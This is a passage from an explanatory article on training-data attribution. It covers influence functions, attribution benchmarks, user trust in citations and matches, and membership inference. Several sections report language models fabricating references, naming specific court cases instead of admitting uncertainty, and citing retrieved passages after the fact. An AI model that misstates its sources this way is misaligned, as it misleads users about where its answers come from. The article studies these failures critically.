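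|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| B | −1 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 11 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| E | 2 | 15 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −11 |

For the query at 3, the estimated increase in loss from removing C is $6/5=1.2$. Refitting the line without C raises the loss from 0.5 to 3.125, an increase of 2.625, so the estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true size. The approximation assumes a tiny change to the training data, but removing C takes away a fifth of it.

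The query at 10 is far from all the training points, yet its highest score is 9, while the highest score for each of the other two queries is 6. The score of 9 is for A, the training point farthest from the query. A's influence is real, because a small tilt in the line makes a large difference at $x=10$, but hardly anyone would call A the source of the query. With a cut-off of 7, this tool would abstain on the two queries near the training data and name sources for the distant one.

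### Why the list always has a top

A training example scores exactly zero only if its gradient is zero or perpendicular to $H^{-1}g_q$. Point E meets this condition for the query at −1. This would be rare in a model with millions of parameters, so almost every example gets a nonzero score, however small.

Showing only the positive scores does not help. The training gradients add up to zero at the minimum, so the scores for any query add up to zero too, as each column of the table does. Unless every score is zero, at least one must be positive. (Real networks stop somewhat short of the minimum, and many train with an extra penalty term, so for them the sum is only roughly zero.)

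All the scores are zero if the query's gradient is zero, as it would be for a query exactly on the line. In a language model, a memorised passage comes closest to this, because the model predicts it almost perfectly. Its raw scores may well be smaller than those of a new passage that the model predicts badly. This is the reverse of the order an attribution tool needs, since it should name a source for the memorised passage and abstain on the new one.

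### The same examples for many queries

Point C was the top positive example for two different queries because its gradient is large. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020, *RelatIF*) found the same pattern in image classifiers. For each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from MNIST, they identified the training image with the highest influence score. Only 2,704 different training images ranked first. The model gave their correct labels an average probability of just 0.17, so most of these images were unusual or mislabelled.

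Their remedy, relative influence, divides each score by a measure of how much the example affects the model as a whole. One version is

$$\frac{I_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

With this version, the number of different top images rose to 8,582 and their average probability to 0.93. In a model that guesses the language of a surname, the top influences on "Vasyukov" had been Russian names, such as "Bakai", that the model mistook for Japanese. Relative influence instead returned Russian names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov".

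For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit classifier without the top-ranked training example. Removing the example chosen by ordinary influence raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors were about 0.0025, so the first two figures are hard to tell apart. But removing the ordinary-influence choice moved the model's parameters about ten times as far as removing the relative-influence choice. Ranking that example first was not a mistake, because it did affect the prediction, but it also affected a great many others.

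The nearest neighbours made up less than 3% of the top influence lists for the digit classifier, and just over 1% for a small network trained on colour photographs. These models are much simpler than Stable Diffusion, but the result casts doubt on Stable Attribution's premise that the most influential images are the most similar ones.

Relative influence gives more specific lists, but some example still ranks first. In the five-point example, if we rank by size and ignore the sign, C drops from first to fourth for the query at 3, and E, the nearest point, ranks first. Because of the division, relative influence ranks examples by the cosine similarity between the query's gradient and the change each example makes to the parameters. The chance matches that affect an embedding search in a large index can therefore affect relative influence too.

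### Estimation errors and training noise

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is false for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both put the examples in the same order. For one digit image, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For two test images from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15.

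In the small network, the scores agreed well with retraining for the 100 highest-scoring examples, but much less well for 100 examples from the 30th percentile. If no training example matters much to an input, even its top scores may be less reliable too.

Retraining also has problems as a standard. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the data with nothing removed, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing a single image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote that the reason for the fragility was still unclear, and examined the procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

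Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The researchers trained small image classifiers ten times with and without each training example, kept five versions from each run, and tested whether the example's average effect on each test image could be distinguished from this variation. With 500 training photographs and random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.692. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when there is no effect. With 150 digit images, the average was 0.331, and it fell to 0.025 when every run started from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied.

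These figures describe the true effects measured by retraining, so a better estimator would not remove the noise. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, and they advise using attribution only for those. They used tiny training sets, but they point out that each example tends to matter even less in a larger one.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

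More recent work on language models has found useful information in influence scores, though often not in the highest-scoring documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Coalson and others that looked for the training documents that made a 160-million-parameter language model produce toxic text. Leaving out the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

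The document scores combined the effects of common function words, isolated odd tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for the first two and penalised individual tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. The original scores contained a signal about toxicity, but someone who treated the top documents as the sources of a toxic answer would often have been reading harmless text.

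Matlin and colleagues also cite work on fact tracing by Chang and others (2025), which found that some examples that influence a factual answer never state the fact. They contribute by reinforcing the model's handling of a name or a type of relation. Like the style guide in the example about the moon's diameter, they influence the answer without supporting it. Matlin and colleagues also note that the summed scores of several documents don't necessarily equal the effect of the group. One reason, given in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026), is that simple addition counts near-duplicates more than once.

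### Three checks that need no known source

A tester can learn a lot about an influence method without knowing the right answer for any query. The software toolkit quanda includes two checks that don't require known answers, and a third such check needs several training runs.

**One test compares the top lists of unrelated queries.** quanda's Top-K Cardinality is the number of different training examples in the top $k$ across all queries, divided by the maximum possible, $k$ times the number of queries. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Barshan and colleagues' figures for $k=1$ correspond to 0.27 for ordinary influence and 0.86 for relative influence. A low value means that the lists mostly reflect which training examples are unusual, so an appearance at the top is weak evidence about any one query. A high value proves little, because picking one of MNIST's 60,000 training images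 at random for each of 10,000 queries would score about 0.92, higher than either method.

**One test is to repeat the attribution on a model with randomised weights.** Randomising the weights, which are the model's parameters, destroys what the model learned. quanda's Model Randomization metric is the average rank correlation between the original scores and those from the randomised model, and values closer to 0 are better. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) explain in *quanda* that scores which barely change have only a weak connection to the model's behaviour. An embedding search that uses a separate network would get a correlation of exactly 1, because it doesn't use the model. A value near 0 suggests that the scores depend on the weights, but a method that returned random numbers would also score near 0.

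Intermediate values are harder to interpret. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed scores on untrained models and found that several methods still predicted the effects of training data better than chance. An untrained model's gradients already contain some information about which examples will push it in similar directions. A useful method's scores can therefore correlate somewhat with scores from a randomised model, but the part they share cannot be evidence of what a particular model learned.

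The tester should train several models on the same data with different seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, and compare the top lists for each query. If the lists differ, one run is not enough evidence to present the top item as a source, whether the estimate or the true effect is unstable. If the lists agree, the method may still be wrong. In their digit experiment, Nguyen and colleagues call a score based on the cosine between gradients overconfident because its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects.

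Outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model, but they may be able to train smaller stand-ins if they know its general design and have its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from an image classifier with a similar design and a quarter of the original's parameters were almost as accurate as scores from the original design. Scores from a larger model with a less similar design were much less accurate.

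### The linear datamodeling score

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with the usual benchmark for these methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. The tester draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size (half the data, for example), and retrains the model on each. For one query, let $f(S_j)$ be the output of the model trained on $S_j$, and let $s_i$ be the attribution score of example $i$. Then

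$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The final figure is the average over all queries. A value of 1 means that adding up the scores puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the scores predict nothing.

This is a sensible test of whether a method predicts the effects of training data, but it doesn't test whether the method can abstain. Suppose we multiply every score by a positive number $c$ and add a constant $d$. Each subset's total becomes $c$ times the old total plus $d$ times the size of the subset. Since all the subsets have the same size, their order doesn't change, and neither does the LDS. A method can therefore get the same LDS whether it assigns every example a large influence or a negligible one, and it must distinguish those cases to abstain.

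A method can get a perfect LDS on a query that has no source. For example, an output of 0.5 might be the sum of contributions from 10,000 training examples, where the contributions all differ and none is larger than 0.0001. A method that reports every contribution exactly will rank all the subsets correctly and get an LDS of 1. But removing any single example changes the output by at most 0.0001, so no single example is the source under any reasonable cut-off.

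Zhang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on passages from a collection called WikiText-2, then scored those passages with an attribution method called TRAK. The scores had an LDS of 0.1613. When they computed the scores on the original GPT-2, which had not trained on the passages, the LDS was slightly better, at 0.1821. They were using the original model in place of the fine-tuned one to save compute, and it worked well as a substitute. But TRAK still ranked the passages, even though none of them had influenced the original model.

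The LDS also concerns what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas someone who asks where a particular picture came from is asking about one model. *Daunce* (2025) describes its target as the expected output over the randomness of training, and *ExPLAIND* (2025) contrasts this average with the specific run that produced a given model.

A benchmark that accounts for the size of the scores would help, but it would not be enough either. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, imagine a developer who pays data owners in proportion to their scores and secretly halves every score. This raises the prediction error, but an outsider who measures only that error can't tell whether it comes from cheating or from a query that is hard to predict. (The LDS would not change.) They propose checking how close the scores come to the best possible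 ones, using a number of retrainings that does not grow with the size of the training set. This would expose the halved scores, but the best possible scores still form a ranking, and somebody has to decide whether its top item matters enough to name.

### What influence methods were built to do

Researchers who defend influence methods can fairly reply that the methods were designed to estimate effects, not to pick out a single source. An outlier that tops every list is a nuisance for a reader who wants an explanation, but Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is very useful to a developer looking for mislabelled data. Matlin and colleagues want to use influence to discover what kinds of text are worth training on. They note that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of data are different questions, and that an estimate for one does not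 settle the others.

A newer paper, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), also addresses the objection that the mathematics assumes a single minimum. It starts from a method that needs more computation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final parameters would have differed if an example had counted for less. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate this method after long enough training, even when the loss has many minima.

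They also want attribution to predict how the whole range of possible models would change, and they disagree that randomness in training only gets in the way. In one experiment, removing a training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A test like Nguyen and colleagues', which looks for a change in the average, could miss that influence entirely. The experiments are small, though, and the proof doesn't show that the top score for a given query in a large language model is accurate.

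The defence is good for the methods, but it doesn't cover a product that displays their rankings under the heading "sources". Such a product needs a rule for when to name no source, and influence scores have one advantage over similarity scores for setting that rule. $I_i/n$ estimates a change in loss, so a tester can compare it with how much the loss on the same query varies between training runs. If the top example's estimated effect is smaller than that variation, the tool has little basis for naming that example as a source.

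## Why readers believe matches and citations

A tool that names sources on weak grounds does harm mainly when its users don't notice. Experiments on citations suggest that they often don't, partly because few of them look at the cited sources. Most of this research concerns chatbots that cite web pages, and it usually measures whether people trust the answer, not whether they believe the answer came from the cited page. It therefore applies to attribution tools only indirectly.

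### Real, random and missing citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. The addresses either led to pages relevant to the answer or came at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

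| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Five citations did not clearly do better than one, since the difference of 0.07 could easily be chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but the 0.13 figure is weak support for this. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives it a standard error of about 0.1. The true error could be larger, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent when each person gave about ten of them. The safer conclusion is that relevant citations raise trust and random ones raise it less, if at all.

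Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. When the citation they checked was random, the average rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation. Checking may have reduced misplaced trust, but participants chose when to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look. Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that doubt led to checking. Participants who uncovered a random citation rated later answers about as highly as before.

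Even the relevant pages in the experiment were not ChatGPT's sources. The researchers searched Google for each finished answer and displayed the top results, so participants were reacting to matches found for an existing text, much like visitors to Stable Attribution's gallery.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of US adults. They showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and measured trust by agreement with five statements about the answer. Reference links raised both trust and people's willingness to share the answer, and the researchers detected no difference between valid and invented links. The effect of links on trust was significant for only three of the nine questions, on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI.

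The two experiments gave different results on whether bad citations are less convincing than good ones, possibly because Ding and colleagues' random addresses came from questions on other subjects, whereas an invented link can look right for the subject. An attribution tool's matches are more like the invented links in this respect, because the tool selects them for their resemblance to the input.

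Other studies also find that people check few references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often people used the references in several chatbots. ChatGPT's users used them most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. But when Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time.

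Professional readers aren't much stricter. In a survey of researchers, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 39 of 94 authors copied reference entries without checking them and 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Interviewees in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) assumed citations were sound until something made them suspicious.

Real sources can still help people catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 31.8% of the time if its response included sources, compared with 21.8% if it included neither sources nor an explanation. The improvement is worthwhile, but more than two-thirds of the answers given with sources were still wrong.

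### Explanations that carry no information

Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but no content, such as "we recommend this because our system selected it". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with mixed results. In a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations changed people's trust as much as real ones did. In another study, people agreed with an AI classifier more often when given a placebic explanation than when given none. But in two other experiments, placebic explanations increased trust or made content moderation seem less biased only when they seemed to come from a human rather than a machine.

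*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that none of its explanations, some of which were random, increased self-reported trust. For the most accurate of its three classifiers, adding an explanation reduced trust. So people don't believe everything that looks like a reason, and a tool's matches probably need to look plausible to convince them.

Plausibility can be enough to convince readers, though. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated separately from the answer, and the lowest to the model's own reasoning traces, which they found helpful only 56.5% of the time. This result is more relevant to attribution than most, because participants were judging how an output came about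 and preferred accounts unconnected to that process. The more convincing explanations also made them worse at noticing wrong answers.

### Training examples shown as explanations

The closest thing to a test of an attribution display comes from research on image classifiers. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes an experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane in which people judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, 80% of which were correct. Some people also saw similar digits from the training data, presented as an explanation. These examples did not change how people judged the correct readings, but they made the wrong ones seem significantly more correct.

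This may be partly reasonable. If somebody's 4 looks like a 9, seeing several training 9s that resemble it helps to explain the mistake. But the examples don't make the system's answer any more correct, and participants rated correctness as well as reasonableness. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that people who saw the examples viewed the errors as "less incorrect". The examples didn't improve their opinion of the system as a whole.

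*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) tested a more elaborate display on 163 people. The display put a misclassified image next to its nearest neighbour in the training set, sometimes with a box around the relevant part of each picture. In the paper's paraphrase of one such display, the network saw a lemon because it had learned from an earlier image with a similar part. But a nearest-neighbour search had chosen that image, so the display presents similarity as influence, as Stable Attribution did.

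Expertise may not protect people from displays like these. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that high-quality examples can deceive, and cites a study in which accurate examples shown with wrong advice misled experts more easily than non-experts. Some people also want such explanations. The machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) generally welcomed the idea of understanding a model through its training data.

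All these participants judged a system's decisions, and none were asked whether a particular training image had caused a decision. In a direct test, people would see a tool's best matches for new photographs mixed with its matches for real copies, and say which ones were sources. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### What makes a match persuasive

The best available explanation of why matches persuade comes from what the tools display. A match is a particular painting with a title and an artist, and the user can open it and confirm that it exists. Opening a chatbot's citation can expose a false claim, because the page may not contain the fact that the chatbot attributed to it. Opening a match only confirms that the picture exists and looks similar. If the tool claims that the picture influenced the output, nothing on the screen can contradict that claim. This is one reason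 to doubt that the benefit found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* would carry over to attribution tools.

The pictures also usually appear side by side, which invites the user to look for shared features, and some will nearly always turn up. Suppose two landscapes can agree in 40 respects, such as the height of the horizon, the season and the direction of the light, and unrelated landscapes agree in each respect one time in ten. Two unrelated landscapes will then share four features on average. If the features are independent, the chance that they share none is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. A tool that picks the best match out of millions will find one that shares many more. The user notices the shared features and has little reason to count the differences.

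What the display lacks is a comparison with the best match for an input that has no source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a match is a source, after we see a strong resemblance, are

$$\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{strong resemblance}\mid\text{source})}{P(\text{strong resemblance}\mid\text{no source})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of real sources strongly resemble the input, and that a given match has a 10% chance of being a source before we look at it. If only 5% of random pictures resemble the input that strongly, a user who compares the match with a random picture will multiply the odds by 19 and get a probability of 68%. But the tool returns the most similar picture it can find. If 80% of its best matches for inputs without a source look just as similar, the correct multiplier is about 1.2, and the probability rises only from 10% to 12%. This mistake is easy to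 make because people know roughly how alike two random pictures are but don't know how alike an input and its best match usually are.

### References recalled from memory

People also ask language models directly where an answer came from. A model without a search tool can only generate a reference the way it generates any other text, so it may name a work that doesn't exist. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder were the first to measure this problem. They checked 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, while the newer GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Many of the fabricated references combined real authors with an invented title, so a reader who recognises an author's name can't assume that the work exists.

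*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that error rates in published studies range from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for references. Some of those models are several years old, so the range may not reflect current error rates. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a sharp rise in non-existent references across four collections of research papers, steepest from 2024 onwards. It also found a steep rise in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar, so a quick search may seem to confirm them.

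*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 language models on 1,000 US court opinions. The models were given a description of each legal problem and asked, without a search tool, which earlier cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its citations that were right with the share of the court's citations it found.

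Chen and colleagues then took every answer that scored 40 or less on this task and two related ones, and counted how many named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. The models almost never found the right cases, but 20 of them named a specific case in more than 94% of these low-scoring answers, and the other, GPT-5 mini, did so in 89%. These shares don't measure how often the models invented cases, because a real case that the court didn't cite also counts as wrong. The instructions also told the models to list cases directly, which may have discouraged them from abstaining.

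### Citations to retrieved pages

Many chatbots search the web or a document collection first and give the model what they find. The cited page usually exists, but the model may have already known the answer and picked a page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced what the model wrote by being in the prompt, not through training.

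Some systems fail this test by design, because they generate the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that reads the documents first does better. They gave Cohere's Command R+ real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. When the model cited a passage for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they pasted that phrase onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The pasted phrase had no context, so it didn't support the answer.

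When they pasted the phrase onto a random passage, the model cited that passage for it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for passages that were relevant to the question but that the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract overstates this by claiming that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage already on the right subject after a phrase was planted in it, and ordinary answers contain no planted phrases. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that inserting text may change how the model arrives at its answer. The experiment does establish that this model would often cite a passage merely for containing the right words, but it covers only one model, from 2024.

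### Models trained to cite their training documents

A third approach is to teach the model which document each fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made 100,000 documents out of facts about fictional people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a small language model on all the documents, then used half of them to fine-tune it to answer questions with a citation. On questions about the other half, the best version answered 88.8% correctly. When its answer was right, its first-choice identifier was right 47.3% of the time.

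This worked only when they repeated the identifier after every sentence or had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. When they put a single identifier at the end of each document and didn't have the model recite, the model learned to link the identifier to the whole document but not to individual facts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document helped little with most of the collections. They got better results by also generating practice questions that went from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct for a model with 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

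| Documents | Title added at the end | With practice questions | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because it could write any title, while the trained model could choose only from titles in the collection. Huang and colleagues also had a language model make up titles for web pages that lacked a good one, and GPT-4.1 could hardly have guessed these. Despite its advantage, the trained model got about 70% of its citations wrong even in its best result.

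A correct citation also means different things in the two studies. Each of Khalifa and colleagues' invented facts came from one document, so the right identifier points to where the model learned the fact. Huang and colleagues counted a citation to Wikipedia or a web page as correct if the document supported the statement. Their model's original training data probably included many of the Wikipedia facts, so the model could have learned them before it was trained on the documents with titles attached.

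Neither study tests whether the model can decline to cite a source. Khalifa and colleagues inserted the marker that opens a citation after each answer and allowed only identifiers from the training data, so the model had to cite a real document even if it couldn't identify the fact's source. In *LegalCiteBench*, models are asked only for cases that exist.

Huang and colleagues accidentally came close to running a no-source test. One of their baseline models was not trained on the documents, but they still asked it about the fictional ones, which were newer than its original training data. To describe its sources truthfully, the model would have had to say that its answers came from none of the listed documents. But the benchmark scored citations by whether they gave the title of the document that contained the answer. The model gave that title in 0.9% of its citations, and an answer with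 no citation would have scored zero for recall.

### Labels, warnings and instructions not to guess

Researchers have tested several ways to make people less trusting. Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI's answer according to the model's confidence, and this reduced trust. It did so both when people saw only orange, for low confidence, and when they saw green for high confidence as well, though orange alone reduced it more. They describe the effect as holding whether confidence was high or low, but no group saw green alone. A general explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average. (It was Google's own text, which assured readers that the system used high-quality web results.)

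Warren and colleagues compared more displays in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw one exchange about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the chatbot was either right or wrong. The answer came with a confidence label, a more prominent version of that label, a percentage, icons for its sources, icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing. The displays slightly affected people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw.

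The interviews that preceded this experiment suggest that percentages confuse readers. Some of the eight interviewees thought "85% confidence" was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. A tool that labels a painting "85% match" could cause the same confusion, since the number could be a similarity score, the probability that the painting is a source, or the artist's share of the credit. The interviewees also wanted to see the exact passage that a citation relied on, which would at least make it easier to check whether the source supports the answer.

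*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that when the AI was wrong, users answered correctly 31.8% of the time with sources alone, 23.1% with sources and an explanation, and 17.2% with an explanation alone. A developer who wants users to examine a match critically should therefore be wary of adding a fluent paragraph about why it is the source. OLMoTrace instead carries a warning that its documents are not causes of the output, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether such a warning changes what users believe.

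The other option is to change what the model says. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to their legal prompts telling three open models not to guess if they were not certain of a citation, and to state that they could not verify one. The share of poor answers that named a specific case fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3 14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral 7B. The citations the models still gave were no more accurate than before. All three got almost nothing right, so they should have declined nearly every time, but the most cautious declined 37% of the time.

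## Collecting test inputs known to have no source

To test whether a tool can abstain, a tester needs no-source inputs, for which "no source found" is the right answer. These are hard to collect because training sets are enormous and an input that has no source under one claim may have one under another.

| Kind of input | Claims it can test | How it most often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Material created after the training cutoff | Presence | The stated cutoff is wrong, or the new item repeats older text |
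| Unpublished material | Presence | It differs from the published items it stands in for |
| Invented documents | Support and presence | The invention matches something real, or later gets into a training set |
| Items deleted before retraining | Presence and influence | Near-copies stay in the training set |
| Random strings drawn before publication | Presence | They look nothing like the inputs that people will really submit |

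None of these methods can establish that nothing resembles the input, so somebody has to compare it with its nearest neighbours in the index. A test of influence also needs an output from the model.

### Material newer than the model

Recent inputs are the easiest to collect. Developers usually state a cutoff date for their training data, and a tester can pick articles or photographs from after that date. But the stated date is often wrong. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a resource such as Wikipedia can end at a very different date from the reported one. They blame this on incomplete removal of duplicates and on old material in newer web crawls.

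*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about dated events. It estimated September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI had declared July 2024. The model's own answer was September 2021.

The earliest of these dates isn't safe, because a model may have trained on a few articles from early 2024 without learning enough to answer questions about that period. An article from then could still have a source. Even the declared date may be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it, and that the date may cover only the main stage of training and not the user feedback that developers collect afterwards. The release date is safer. If the developer published the model's weights, nothing written after their release can have been in the training data. If a company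 runs the model on its own servers, the tester also has to make sure that the company hasn't updated it since.

A new item can also contain old text that has a source, such as background paragraphs that a news report reuses from last year.

Test inputs should include new writing on old subjects, because a new article about a recent event may be too easy a test. If an article describes a storm that happened after the index was built, the index holds nothing about that storm, and the best match will probably score lower than usual. A tool could abstain on a hundred such articles and still name false sources for a new essay about the French Revolution.

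### Why membership inference cannot prove training

Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's training data, so some try to judge from the model's behaviour whether the data included a particular item. Researchers call this membership inference. A newspaper might find, for example, that a model predicts one of its articles suspiciously well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this kind of evidence is unsound, because nobody can show how often it would lead to a false accusation.

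Let $x$ be the article, $D_0$ the training set without it, and $T(f,x)$ some measure of how model $f$ behaves on the article, such as its loss. The newspaper counts any result in a range $S$ as proof. Its false positive rate is then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big].$$

The probability is over models trained without $x$, so estimating it directly means training many such models. The newspaper doesn't know what else was in the training set, and couldn't afford to train the models even if it did.

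People who use membership inference therefore test the method on other items they know were absent from the training data, and count how often it flags them. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how this check can mislead. Suppose a model that never saw $x$ has a loss of 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. Its loss on every other absent item is 1. If a loss below 0.5 counts as proof that the model was trained on an item, the method wrongly flags $x$ half the time, but the check on the other items finds no false positives.

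Substitute articles from after the cutoff mention later events and may differ in topic and style, so a model can behave differently on them for reasons unrelated to training. Meeus and others tried to avoid this by comparing papers posted in the month before a model's cutoff with papers posted in the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this comparison only helps somebody whose document dates from just before the cutoff. The comparison may also fail to detect anything, because the developer might have collected that kind of document a year earlier.

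Unpublished drafts seem better, since an author can say for certain that they were never online. Maini and others proposed comparing a model's behaviour on a published text with its behaviour on earlier drafts. But a finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, which is enough to spoil the comparison. Zhang and colleagues consider a second problem more serious and illustrate it with Harry Potter.

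If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, she could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web with every excerpt from the books removed would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Publishing the books changed the rest of the training data, so a fair comparison would require rewriting everything anybody ever wrote about them and retraining the model.

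A person testing an attribution tool has an easier job than the newspaper. The tester can count how often the tool names a source across many no-source inputs, without any retraining. But the result only holds for inputs like the ones in the test. A tool that wrongly names sources for 1% of new press releases may do so for 30% of new sonnets, and neither figure gives the chance of error for one disputed painting.

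### Choosing documents by coin flip

Someone who controls the training run can get around most of these difficulties by choosing at random which documents to leave out. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from question-and-answer sites. The documents in each pair were of the same kind and about equal in length and in how hard they were for the model to predict. The researchers picked one document from each pair at random to include in the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the result with the institute's own model.

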